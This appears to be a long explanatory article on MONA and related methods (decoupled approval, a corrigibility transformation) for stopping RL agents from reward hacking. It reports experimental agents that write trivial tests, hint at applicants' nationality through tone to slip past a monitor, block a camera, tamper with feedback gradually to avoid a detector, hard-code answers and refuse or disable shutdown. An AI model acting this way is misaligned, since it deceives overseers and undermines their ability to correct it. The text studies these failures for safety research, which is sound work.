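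- After about 500 updates, the ordinary RL agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it used a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list.
- Later still, the ordinary RL agent settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same value.

Two details of the reward made this strategy more attractive. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program's score, so tests that scored 0.5 lower would reduce the total reward by 0.05, while passing one more test out of ten added 0.1. The length penalty was 0.002 per character, so leaving out the sorting command reduced the penalty by 0.016. Lindner told Filan that the team used this penalty to discourage a single-step hack in which the program lists the expected answers. Neither detail gives a MONA agent a reason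 to write weak tests, because its update for the tests never includes the program's score.

It is less obvious why the MONA agent wrote good tests. If a judge checks only validity and correctness, ten copies of one easy test should earn full reward. MONA removes the extra reward for weak tests but does not penalise them, and Filan pointed out that they are also the easiest to write. Lindner replied that the model did not start out with a habit of writing trivial tests, and that nothing under MONA would push it towards one. He also suspected that the judge scored more comprehensive tests slightly higher, even though its instructions covered only correctness.

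The researchers did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so it is unclear how much the results depended on this hidden preference. But the preference can't explain the difference between the two methods, because both used the same judge. Most likely, a mild preference for good tests was enough under MONA, while under ordinary RL the reward for an easy second step outweighed it. The researchers also confirmed that agents trained with either method tried the hack during training, so a failure to discover it doesn't explain why the MONA agent avoided it.

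### Deciding on loans from the agent's own summary

In the second task, the agent summarises the relevant facts of an invented loan application, then decides from that summary alone whether to accept the application. The designers do not want the applicant's nationality to affect the decision. A frozen copy of Gemini monitors the summary and subtracts up to 1 from the reward if the summary mentions or hints at nationality. The decision earns 1 if it matches the answer on record and −1 otherwise.

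The researchers built the data so that using nationality would increase an agent's reward. They first marked each application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise. They then reversed 30 per cent of these answers at random. Finally, they made every applicant marked "accept" Welsh and every other applicant English. Nationality therefore predicts the recorded answer every time, while the applicant's finances predict it 70 per cent of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can get an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that uses it can reach 1.

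The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary RL agent scored higher than an agent could without information about nationality. The monitor penalized each agent's summaries by less than 0.002 on average. The ordinary RL agent's summaries must therefore have conveyed nationality indirectly.

To check this, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and left everything else the same, including the recorded answer. An agent's reward would fall from 1 to −1 if it relied entirely on nationality, and stay at 0.4 if it relied on finances. In five runs of each method, the ordinary RL agent's reward fell sharply and the MONA agent's barely moved. Only the nationality had changed, so it must have caused the change in the ordinary RL agent's decisions.

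The MONA agent made surprisingly good decisions, given that the monitor gave it no credit for a useful summary. Lindner explained to Filan that each application contained only about five to ten relevant facts and the summary had no length limit, so the model could repeat most of them. He expected performance to drop with long applications and short summaries unless the approval also rewarded including the right information.

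Filan also pointed out that even under MONA, the second step earns a reward for matching the biased answers. If the summaries contained accidental traces of nationality, the agent could learn to use them in its decision. Lindner thought this might happen with stronger training, particularly here, where the hidden information is a single choice between two nationalities. He thought it much less likely when a hack requires more information.

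### Did the loan agent learn to evade the monitor?

A mistake in one experiment suggests that the monitor's penalty was not what taught the ordinary RL agent to be indirect. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. The results were qualitatively the same. The agent still did not mention nationality openly, although doing so would have raised its reward for the summary and made the decision easier.

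Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began, so it seldom tried stating it openly. The penalty therefore can't have made the summaries indirect. The main result does not depend on the penalty, because the reward for the decision created the incentive to convey nationality. But the experiment is weaker evidence that penalising an agent for what it writes will teach it to hide things.

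A second check asked whether the loan hack really needed two steps. Perhaps the summary did all the work, and any reader would have made the same decision. The researchers gave each agent's summaries to a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash and let it decide. They then calculated how much of the trained agent's reward depended on making the decision itself:

(reward with the agent's own decision − reward with the frozen model's decision) / reward with the agent's own decision

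For example, if the agent earned 0.4 and the frozen model earned 0.2 from the same summaries, the result would be 50 per cent. That is roughly the figure for the MONA agent, which wrote neutral summaries and learned to make good decisions from them.

For ordinary RL, the figure started low and rose to a similar level by the end of training. The researchers conclude that the agent found two hacks. It first learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen model as well. This hack needed little coordination between the steps, and they class it as a single-step hack. Later, the agent learned to read nationality from its own summaries better than the frozen model could, which needed both steps.

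The early hack still depended on trajectory-level reward. The summary earned nothing at its own step for conveying nationality, so the agent learned to convey it only because the reward for the decision counted towards the summary. Whether MONA will prevent a hack depends on whether the reward for the harmful step arrives at that step or later, so the number of steps in the hack is an imperfect guide. If the developer used a frozen model's decisions to calculate approval, the reward would arrive immediately. The next section describes what happened when the team tried this.

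### Camera Dropbox and an agent that already hacks

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is the camera-blocking task from the first section. The grid is four squares by four, and each attempt lasts up to 50 moves.

Each move earns −0.01 until a box goes in, so a one-step agent needs approval to tell which moves help. The researchers calculated this approval using a second policy, trained with a corrected reward that gave +1 for the first box and −1 for any further one. The approval for an action was the future reward that this second policy could expect afterwards. If it would need six more moves to push in a box, its expected reward would be 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. If the agent carried a box towards the camera and made the task two moves longer, the expected reward would fall to 0.92. The move scores lower, without any specific penalty for blocking the camera, because it delays the first box and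 the second policy would not use the blocked camera to earn a second reward.

A developer would not normally have the corrected reward, and Lindner, speaking to Filan, described using it as cheating. The experiment shows how the optimisation horizon affects an agent when good approval is available, but not how a developer could obtain that approval.

For one version, the researchers trained neural networks with PPO and averaged ten trials of each method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* gives the final rates from the data they released:

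| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked | Intended behaviour | Failed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The difference is large, but these figures are not an independent replication. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* took them from the released files and did not rerun the full PPO training of about a million steps.

MONA could have produced this result by no longer rewarding the hack, as the theorem predicts, or merely by leading the agent to explore other parts of the grid. Lindner told Filan that this exploration effect does occur. Once the agent learns a good first move, it spends more of its training in the states that follow, so it comes across the hack less often.

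To separate the two, the researchers started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. This agent began by performing the hack in every attempt, so lack of experience couldn't explain why it later stopped. It unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as much training as an agent starting from scratch. The researchers plotted the best of three runs and report that the others were qualitatively similar. This is the most direct evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, although it comes from a small grid where the overseer's approval was excellent.

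### Horizons between one step and the whole task

A developer who finds one step too restrictive can let a few later rewards count. Farquhar and colleagues call this M-step myopia. The action at step i maximises the expected value of

rᴵ(i) + γ rᴵ(i+1) + … + γᴹ⁻¹ rᴵ(i+M−1) + rᴬ

The sum contains M immediate rewards, and the approval covers whatever comes after them. If M is 1, this is MONA, and if M is the length of the task, it is ordinary RL. (The formula in the paper includes one more immediate reward, but its experiments treat M = 1 as MONA, and the version above does the same.)

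The two language-model tasks have two steps each, so the researchers could test only the extremes. In Camera Dropbox, they could try every horizon from 1 to 50. They stopped value iteration after M passes, which limits the horizon as in the earlier four-step example. They added approval to the reward at every step of the window, not only at the end, so this version matches the formula exactly only when M is 1.

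With perfect approval, the agent behaved as intended at a horizon of one step. At longer horizons it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack took few moves and eventually from all of them. Lindner told Filan that the behavior changes when the horizon is long enough to cover both the preparation and the extra reward.

The researchers then made the approval less reliable by adding random noise. An agent with a short horizon often failed the task, but a longer horizon restored good performance because the agent could rely more on real rewards and less on the overseer. Lindner said the noise had little effect on the horizon at which hacking began, because that horizon depends on how many moves the hack takes. The shortest useful horizon therefore became longer, which narrowed the range of horizons that were both safe and useful. He gave roughly 5 to 15 steps as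 an example of a range that still worked.

He had expected the noise to do more damage. Its largest reported standard deviation was 0.9, while one wasted move changes the correct approval by only 0.01, so the noise would often hide which of two neighbouring moves was better. But random errors are a mild test because they are no more likely to favour blocking the camera than any other move, whereas a human overseer might make the same mistake repeatedly. Lindner agreed that systematic errors could cause more trouble, especially if they rewarded preparing for a hack.

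Three variations help to explain the results:

- **No approval.** The agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. This fits the idea that the short horizon provides the safety and approval provides the competence.
- **Larger grids.** Both the intended behaviour and the hack required longer horizons, and the overall pattern stayed the same.
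- **A harder hack.** In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared.

To choose a horizon using the last result, a developer would need to know the length of the shortest harmful strategy. Developers usually would not know this, so the researchers recommend a conservative estimate.

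A longer horizon does not always lead to a higher return, either. Lindner described a counterexample with two paths of three steps each. His numbers were approximate, but they match the totals in the paper:

| Path | Rewards | Total after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | +1, −10, +100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1, +10, −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

An agent with a horizon of one step takes the upper path and ends with 91. With a horizon of two, it takes the lower path and ends with −91, but with a horizon of three, it takes the upper path again. Because of cases like this, the researchers could not prove a general rule that shorter horizons are safer or that longer ones perform better. Lindner told Filan that they found no assumptions they were happy with that would guarantee such a rule.

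Horizons longer than one step also let distant rewards influence an action indirectly. Suppose a task has three steps and M is 2. The third step's reward is left out of the update for the first action but included in the update for the second, so it changes what the agent will do at the second step. That changes the second reward, which counts in the update for the first action. Farquhar and colleagues expect this influence to be more benign than direct optimisation, but say its effects are hard to predict.

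### What small environments can establish

In each of these tasks, the researchers knew what good behaviour looked like, so they could test programs on problems with known answers, calculate the best loan score without nationality, and count the boxes in the hole. They could also change one thing at a time. Together, these provide strong evidence that letting the second reward count towards the first step caused the hack in the two language-model tasks. This would be harder to establish for a commercial coding agent, because nobody would have a complete record of what the agent should have done.

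The experiments can't show how often such hacks arise in practice, because the researchers chose tasks in which a hack would earn a high reward and an agent could find it with little training. Lindner acknowledged to Filan that nobody who wanted a better coding agent would build one this way. The team had begun with more complex tasks, but language-model agents at the time didn't explore sensible strategies often enough for multi-step training to work. By the time of the interview, he thought such experiments would be much easier, and he most wanted to see follow-up work with realistic tests.

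Ordinary RL does not always settle on a strategy that earns more total reward, even when the agents find it. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in an auction environment that they left out of their main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in half of them. With MONA, the agents learned from one auction at a time, and each bid up to its limit, as the researchers had predicted. Under ordinary RL, the researchers expected the agents to learn to take turns winning at a very low price, which would have earned both of them more over the whole series. The agents tried this in several ways, and their rewards rose when they did, but they always returned to competitive bidding. The researchers suspect that the training set-up was the cause, since two agents were learning at once and the episodes were much longer.

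## How the overseer's approval is produced, and when later outcomes re-enter

Training each step on its own score removes the incentive for a harmful first step only if the score leaves out what the agent later gains from it. An overseer who forecasts the rest of the task could include that gain in the score. If the overseer forecasts the measured reward perfectly, one-step training teaches the same behaviour as ordinary RL.

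### Why a short horizon is not enough

In every state, a policy that maximises the return picks an action with the highest Q\*(s, a), the expected return if the agent acts optimally afterwards. Now suppose a developer pays out Q\* as the reward for each step and ignores everything later:

R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a), with γ = 0

In every state, the agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward R, which is also the action with the highest Q\*. It therefore behaves like an agent that maximises the sum of the original rewards.

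*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses this construction as the first stage of a method for making agents accept shutdown. This stage alone does not make the agent any safer. If avoiding shutdown raised the original return, it also raises Q\*, so the one-step agent still gets more reward for avoiding shutdown.

In the coding example, the answer depends on what the overseer adds to the judge's score for the tests. The last row of the table assumes that the program's real quality is 0.5 after either kind of test.

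| Reward for the first step | Weak tests | Careful tests | What the agent learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 0.8 | 0.9 | Careful tests |
| Judge's score + a fifth of the program's forecast score | 1.0 | 1.0 | Either |
| Judge's score + the program's full forecast score (Q\*) | 1.8 | 1.4 | Weak tests |
| Judge's score + a forecast of how well the program really works | 1.3 | 1.4 | Careful tests |

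The tipping point of one fifth matches the discount factor of 0.2 found earlier, because a forecast weighted by one fifth affects the first step exactly as a later reward with γ = 0.2 would. The overseer uses foresight in both of the last two rows, which differ only in what it predicts. The hack returns when the overseer predicts how high the attempt will score, but not when it predicts how good the program will be.

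### Six ways to produce approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. They expect approval that depends more on actual outcomes to lead to higher measured rewards and less safety, provided the agent optimises well.

The most cautious overseer approves an action according to how much it would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. The agent then has no reason to set up a hack that the overseer would not carry out. It also has no reason to take a good first step that the overseer would not know how to follow up, so this version restricts the agent the most.

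Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one and carrying it out. The overseer can therefore predict how useful an action will be if the agent itself continues, without watching what the agent does next. The agent can then learn strategies beyond the overseer's ability, as long as the overseer can see why each step helps. Farquhar and colleagues think this kind of approval will often be the right choice, and they classify their main experiments as using it. But the agent still has an incentive to make its action look more useful than it is.

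An overseer can also delegate the forecast to a research team or a prediction market, in which traders bet on the result. Better forecasters can recognise the value of more strategies, but they may not tell the overseer everything they notice. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary hints at the applicant's nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and bid up the price. The overseer would then give high approval because of that price, without knowing why it was high.

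The remaining methods run the task instead of forecasting its outcome. If the overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the resulting reward as approval, the agent gains nothing from hacks that the overseer would almost never complete, but it does gain from nudging the overseer into completing one without noticing. If the agent finishes the task in a simulator, a perfect simulation restores the incentives of ordinary RL, while an imperfect one gives the agent no reason to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks. If the agent finishes the task in the real environment and the overseer calculates approval from the rewards it collects, the method is equivalent to ordinary RL.

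Applied to the coding example, the six methods divide as follows.

| Source of approval for the tests | Likely approval for weak tests |
|---|---|
| The overseer's own plan for writing the program | Low, because the overseer would want tests that expose mistakes |
| The overseer's forecast of the agent's progress | Low, if the overseer sees that easy tests won't expose the agent's mistakes |
| A prediction market on the program's measured score | High, because traders expect a score of 1.0 instead of 0.5 |
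| The overseer writes the program and runs the agent's tests | High, because the same program passes all the weak tests and half the careful ones |
| The agent writes the program in a simulator | High, for the same reason |
| The agent writes the program for real | High, as in ordinary RL |

When the overseer writes the program, nobody cheats at the second step. But the overseer can still reward weak tests, because those tests determine the score.

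The approval can come from a hand-written rule, human ratings, a model trained on such ratings, or an AI judge that applies written principles. It can also take a long time to produce. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that developers could commission whole research projects to judge actions for offline training. They would also let the agent explain an action before the overseer judges it, although this makes it easier for the agent to get a bad action approved by explaining it persuasively. Their main restriction is that approval should not depend on observing what the action led to. This excludes several automatic ways of labelling steps, such as Math-Shepherd's method of running continuations from each step.

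### The loan task with a frozen decision-maker

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when a developer ignores that restriction. They trained the loan agent with MONA as before, but had a frozen model read each summary and make the loan decision. They then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent's horizon was still one step. Because the frozen model never changed, the agent could not coordinate with a later version of itself.

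The hacking came back anyway. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions changed too. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to that tone.

Two summaries from the ordinary RL runs show how slight such a signal can be. The applicant in both was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The summary described these figures as a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the application said she was Welsh, but as leaving "very little disposable income" when it said she was English. The agent sometimes dwelt on facts that the form had no field for, such as credit history, to make a fairly strong application look weak.

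With a neutral summary, the reward for the decision averages at most 0.4, as before. If a slanted tone let the frozen model match 90 per cent of the recorded answers, the average would double to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and all of it would be credited to the summary at its own step.

The earlier guarantee that a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert behind its approval helps explain this. Here the frozen model took the expert's place, and the agent learned to raise the measured reward by steering that model. Preventing an agent from cooperating with its future self therefore doesn't help if another model or person will complete the hack unintentionally.

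### Hindsight against foresight

A good argument for showing outcomes to overseers is that people are often poor at forecasting, and an agent can exploit this in a single step. Suppose a travel assistant wrongly tells a user that they don't need a visa. The user will probably rate this welcome answer highly if they rate it immediately, but not if they first see a simulation of being turned back at the border.

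Liang and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, RLHS, in 2025. It shows overseers the simulated outcome of an action, and Farquhar and colleagues describe it as a remedy for sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell people what they want to hear. They accept that MONA can't solve sycophancy, but argue that hindsight makes multi-step hacks possible, and cite the loan experiment as an example. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they consider it safer to rely on foresight and to deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as giving overseers AI assistance.

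The loan experiment shows that feedback based on outcomes can fail, and although it did not test RLHS, the reason for the failure suggests when hindsight is dangerous. In the visa example, the assistant's answer has no effect on the border official, so the outcome is an independent check on the answer. In the loan task, the decision-maker had only the summary, and the recorded answers that defined success were biased. Similarly, an overseer who learned that a program had passed all its own tests would think better of those tests even if they were weak, but the result from an independent test suite would not mislead them.

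It is therefore more useful for a developer to ask whether the agent's action could have changed the evidence the overseer sees than whether the feedback looks forward or back. This is harder to determine for a capable agent on a long task, because the agent has more ways to influence the evidence. Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight in that situation. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they would improve monitoring first.

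### Approval learned from examples

The original Camera Dropbox experiment used perfect approval, which a developer would not normally have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the independent researcher Nathan Heath tried to replace it with something closer to a realistic overseer. The study compares five sources of approval:

- an oracle, which is the original perfect approval;
- the oracle with random noise;
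- a misspecified oracle, which has built-in errors;
- a classifier trained on examples of behaviour;
- the same kind of classifier after calibration, which adjusts its probabilities to match how often its predictions come true.

The learned overseer consists of two simple classifiers that take the time, state and action as input. One predicts the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of the hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second. Heath varied the number of training examples (512 or 2,048), the horizon (one step or four) and the type of calibration.

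None of the learned overseers brought back much reward hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of attempts, against 99.9 per cent in the original results with perfect approval. In the other 88 per cent or so, it did neither. Its average true return was −0.363, which is consistent with usually running out of moves, since an attempt that uses all 50 moves without success returns −0.5.

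The lack of hacking is weak evidence of safety because these runs were so short. The original agents trained for about a million steps, while these runs lasted between 768 and 3,072. The best run lasted 1,536 steps, or about 31 full-length attempts if each step is one move. An agent that has barely learned to push a box into the hole has not learned to block a camera first. The original runs also don't show whether ordinary RL would have hacked in so short a time.

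Heath acknowledges this, and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent any coherent behaviour. Most configurations also had only one run. Testing whether learned approval is safe would require training for about as long as the original experiment, repeating each run several times, and checking for hacking in agents that can do the task.

The design has another problem that longer training would not fix. One of the classifiers learns to recognise the hack, which requires labelled examples of it, but MONA's main attraction is that the overseer does not need to recognise the hack. An overseer trained only on examples of useful and useless actions would test that claim better.

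### Asking about one action while taking another

So far, the danger has been that approval includes the payoff of a later hack. An action can also interfere with its own approval, for example by changing the recorded score before the training program reads it. A one-step horizon does not prevent this, because the action increases the reward for that same step.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a remedy. An agent could describe each action to a supervisor and wait for a score before carrying it out. This would be safe, because an action can't corrupt a score that already exists, but slow. Decoupled approval aims for the same effect without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, called the query. Training then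 makes the query more or less likely according to the feedback, and does not use the feedback to update the action taken.

Suppose an agent can either do useful work, which the overseer scores at 1, or tamper with the feedback, which the overseer scores at 0. Tampering adds 10 to the feedback the agent receives at that step.

| Action taken | Action in the query | Supervisor's score | Feedback received |
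|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 1 | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0 | 10 |

If the agent always asks about the action it takes, it receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupling and an even chance of taking each action, it receives an average of (1 + 11)/2 = 6 when it asks about working and (0 + 10)/2 = 5 when it asks about tampering. The difference is 1, the same as it would be without tampering, so the agent learns to work.

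The proof relies on the earlier result that a baseline leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged. Let k be the query and c the amount that tampering adds. The average contribution of c to the update is

E[c ∇log π(k | s)] = E[c] · E[∇log π(k | s)] = 0

The first equality requires c to be independent of the query, so the agent draws its two actions separately. The average update is then the same as with honest feedback, although individual updates are noisier.

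This guarantee fails if tampering affects some queries more than others. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to feedback about tampering itself, as it might if the agent persuaded the supervisor that tampering is good. Queries about tampering would then earn an average of 5, and queries about work would earn 1. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of corruption break their assumption. But some assumption is unavoidable, because an agent can't learn anything from feedback that tampering always overwrites with the same number.

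The researchers tested the method in a 3D game in which an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The game stores feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
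|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| One-step approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training on true rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Switching from ordinary RL to one-step approval accounts for most of the reduction in tampering. Without decoupling, the one-step agents tampered when they came across the blocks while collecting apples, but they did not go looking for the blocks. Decoupling then removed much of this tampering. With policy gradients, the rate fell to that of an agent that gains nothing from moving the blocks and presumably knocks them by accident. Most figures are averages of only two training runs, but Uesato and colleagues report that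 tampering rates varied by less than 3 per cent between runs, except under ordinary RL, where they varied by 20 per cent.

The penalty failed to prevent tampering. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector's automatic stop.

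The approval came from the action values of an agent trained on the true rewards. The Q\* equivalence explains why one-step training on those values could produce a return of 13.7, close to the 14.8 from training on the true rewards. The values included expected reward from apples but none from moving the blocks. A developer without access to the true rewards would need a human supervisor who understood the task well enough to give equally good approval.

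### Removing only the gain from avoiding shutdown

An agent that avoids shutdown can keep collecting rewards, so disabling its off-switch as a first step may raise its total reward even if that step itself loses some. MONA would leave all later rewards out of the first step's credit, apart from what the overseer foresees and approves. Hudson's narrower approach keeps the later rewards and removes only the advantage of avoiding an update, meaning a shutdown or a change of goal. Hudson calls an agent corrigible if its goal gives it no incentive to avoid updates that arrive through proper channels.

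The method first gives the agent a free way to refuse. Every action has two parts: what to do, and whether to accept an update if one arrives. The reward for doing a is then

R(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ

R(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse)

with γ = 0. Here Q(s, a, refuse) is the predicted return under the original goal if the agent did a and refused any update, and δ is a small positive bonus. The agent receives the predicted return for refusing even when it accepts.

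Suppose finishing a task adds 10 to the reward, disabling the off-switch subtracts 1, people ask the agent to stop half the time, and δ is 0.5.

| Choice | Original expected return | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed and refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Proceed and accept updates | 5 | 10.5 |
| Disable the switch and refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch and accept updates | 9 | 9.5 |

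Without the option to refuse, the original agent would choose between 5 and 9, and would disable the switch. With the option, disabling the switch is wasteful, because the agent can refuse without losing reward. The transformed reward makes accepting better than refusing. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not an update arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking a shutdown.

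Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible if two conditions hold. The first is that the original goal is "basic", meaning that its reward does not depend on which goal the agent has. The second is that the agent's goal doesn't affect how the environment responds to its actions, apart from the chance that the goal itself will change. When both hold, the agent also earns the same expected return as under the original goal, up to the first update signal. The proof does not rule out that the agent will block updates when it loses no reward by doing so, so Hudson advises developers to make sure that disrupting the update channels would reduce the agent's reward.

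In one gridworld experiment, an agent's route crossed a tile that shut it down 90 per cent of the time. The agent could cross the tile as it was, refuse, or first press a button to disable it. The table shows results from 64 training runs per method, in the version where this was the only active shutdown tile.

| Training method | Disabled the tile | Refused shutdown | Accepted shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
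| Standard | 0% | 85.9% | 7.8% |
| Standard, with a large reward for shutting down | 0% | 82.8% | 9.4% |
| Standard, with no option to refuse | 79.7% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 0% | 0% | 92.2% |

These results match the arithmetic well. Under standard training, most agents that could refuse shutdown did, and most of those that couldn't disabled the tile. The transformed agents could also refuse but never did. In another version, which added an improper shutdown tile that the agent was supposed to disable, the transformed agents accepted the proper shutdown in 89 per cent of runs.

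A second experiment tested whether agents would accept changes to their goal. The agent earned reward for picking any fruit, but picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe ones. Where fruit was plentiful, transformed agents accepted about 98 per cent of these updates and standard agents about 5 per cent. Agents given a large reward for being updated accepted 96 per cent in the same setting, but they often ignored a ripe fruit next to them to look for a supervised one.

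### Objections to the transformation

The training program has to learn what would happen if the agent refused an update, which seems to require that the agent sometimes refuse. Hudson points out that accepting and refusing lead to the same results when no update arrives, so most experience can be used to estimate the results of both. When an update does arrive, an action marked "refuse" could result in a refusal with only a small probability. A simulator or a pretrained model could reduce the risk further, but an agent may still behave badly before it has learned the new reward.

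How to use the method with a language model is also less obvious, because the model can't list the value of every possible action. A developer could sample several actions, estimate the return for each if the agent refused updates, and compare each estimate with the average to get advantages. This avoids calculating Q for every possible message, but the method then depends on how accurate the estimates are. Hudson notes that errors don't affect the incentive to accept updates, because both rewards include the same estimate and differ only by the bonus. Errors could still make the agent choose a bad action.

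An agent might try to raise its reward by corrupting the estimate. The developer can prevent this by giving the reward after the agent chooses an action but before it carries the action out, as in the slow version of supervised approval. Hudson argues that the method does not depend on trained models pursuing reward, because training reinforces acceptance at every step whether or not the model has a goal.

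Other problems remain open. A corrigible agent could create a second agent that isn't corrigible. Hudson extends the method to cover this, but the extension assumes that developers can tell which actions create new agents. An agent could also do permanent damage before anyone sends an update, or the people in charge might not know what to change. The experiments used only small gridworlds, and Hudson calls the results preliminary.

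The transformation would not help with the coding example. No shutdown is involved, so the reward for the first step would be 1.8 + δ for weak tests and 1.4 + δ for careful ones. The agent would still write weak tests, and it would accept correction if somebody noticed.

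## What training on single steps leaves unsolved, and what it costs

If training credits each step only with its own score, it no longer rewards a harmful first step for raising later rewards. It can still reward a harmful step that scores well by itself, and the agent can still act on goals it learned elsewhere. But the agent also stops learning from good results that its overseer didn't foresee.

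### Hacks that fit inside one step

Suppose the coding agent has written careful tests and now must write a program to sort a list. It can see the tests, so it can write one line for each, such as "if the input is [3, 1, 2], return [1, 2, 3]". This program passes every test and fails on almost any other list. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent this kind of hard-coding, because the reward arrives at the same step as the hack.

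In the running example, an honest program passes half of the careful tests. A hard-coded one would pass them all.

| Tests | Program | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Honest | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Weak | Honest | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Careful | Hard-coded | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

A MONA agent learns the action with the best score at each step, so it would learn the behavior in the last row, writing good tests and a useless program. Ordinary RL would teach the same behavior, because that row also has the highest total. Weak tests are worth writing only if hard-coding is heavily penalized or the agent hasn't discovered it.

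Lindner told Filan that hard-coding did sometimes appear in the experiments, and more often under ordinary RL than under MONA, although he didn't know why. The penalty of 0.002 per character takes 0.8 from a hard-coded program with ten lines of about 40 characters, leaving a reward of 0.2 if it passes every test. An honest program of 150 characters loses 0.3, so it scores higher than the hard-coded one only if it passes more than half of the tests. The penalty therefore works best against hard-coding on easy problems, where honest programs are short and usually correct.

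Hidden tests would be a more direct remedy, because the agent can't list answers to questions it hasn't seen. But the experiment was meant to represent a developer whose only tests are the ones the agent writes.

Farquhar and colleagues argue, on what they call pragmatic grounds, that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent. Lindner gave Filan two reasons. An agent has fewer ways to trick an overseer in one step than in ten. Over many steps, it can also drift into a situation that people don't understand, where they may trust the numerical reward more than their own judgement. A reviewer who reads ten special cases in a row will probably see the trick immediately. The argument is weaker for a single action that is hard to judge, such as a long program with one subtle flaw.

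### Choosing the size of a step

A developer can turn a multi-step hack into a single-step one by moving the boundary between steps. Suppose the coding agent submits its tests and program together, and the developer adds the two scores into one reward. MONA would then teach the agent to write weak tests, because they would raise the reward for that step from 1.4 to 1.8.

Most environments have a natural unit for a step, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to use the largest step they can evaluate accurately, and to keep it safely shorter than any step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. Lindner told Filan about a similar rule, which is to choose the longest step in which the model could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. To find that length, he would study how a model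 might do harm in a given time and test how well overseers judge work of different lengths.

For example, he suggested that a developer might let an agent work on a research task for an hour and then judge its approach, instead of waiting a day for the final result. An hour of work would usually include many tool calls, and the agent can react to the response from each one. If all those calls share one score, training within the hour is ordinary RL. A hack that takes 20 minutes to prepare and another 20 to take effect would fit inside the hour, so the overseer would have to spot it in the work itself. The scheme removes the incentive only for hacks that take effect after the hour ends.

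Shorter steps leave less room for hacks but require more from the overseer. An eight-hour task can be split into eight one-hour steps or 96 five-minute steps. With five-minute steps, the overseer would have to judge after the first one how useful that small piece of work will be over the nearly eight hours that remain. Lindner noted that approval is expensive to produce, and this expense may outweigh any savings in computation from one-step training. Better oversight, such as oversight assisted by other AI systems, would let developers use longer steps. Farquhar and colleagues warn that steps may have to be very short for strongly superhuman agents, and they don't know how short.

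### Long-range goals without a long-range reward

An agent can think further ahead than its optimisation horizon, which only limits the rewards that can train each step. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with language models, which learn to predict one token at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs. A MONA agent needs some foresight, because it earns approval by choosing actions that its overseer expects to be useful later. If it writes a page of reasoning before a tool call, it can plan the rest of the task, including a hack, within that single step.

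The model may also have a reason to carry out the hack, because it can pick up goals from its training text or from an earlier stage of ordinary RL. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage. Filan distinguished bad behaviour that training rewards from bad tendencies that a model already has and keeps because training never removes them. Lindner agreed that MONA mostly addresses the behaviour that training rewards.

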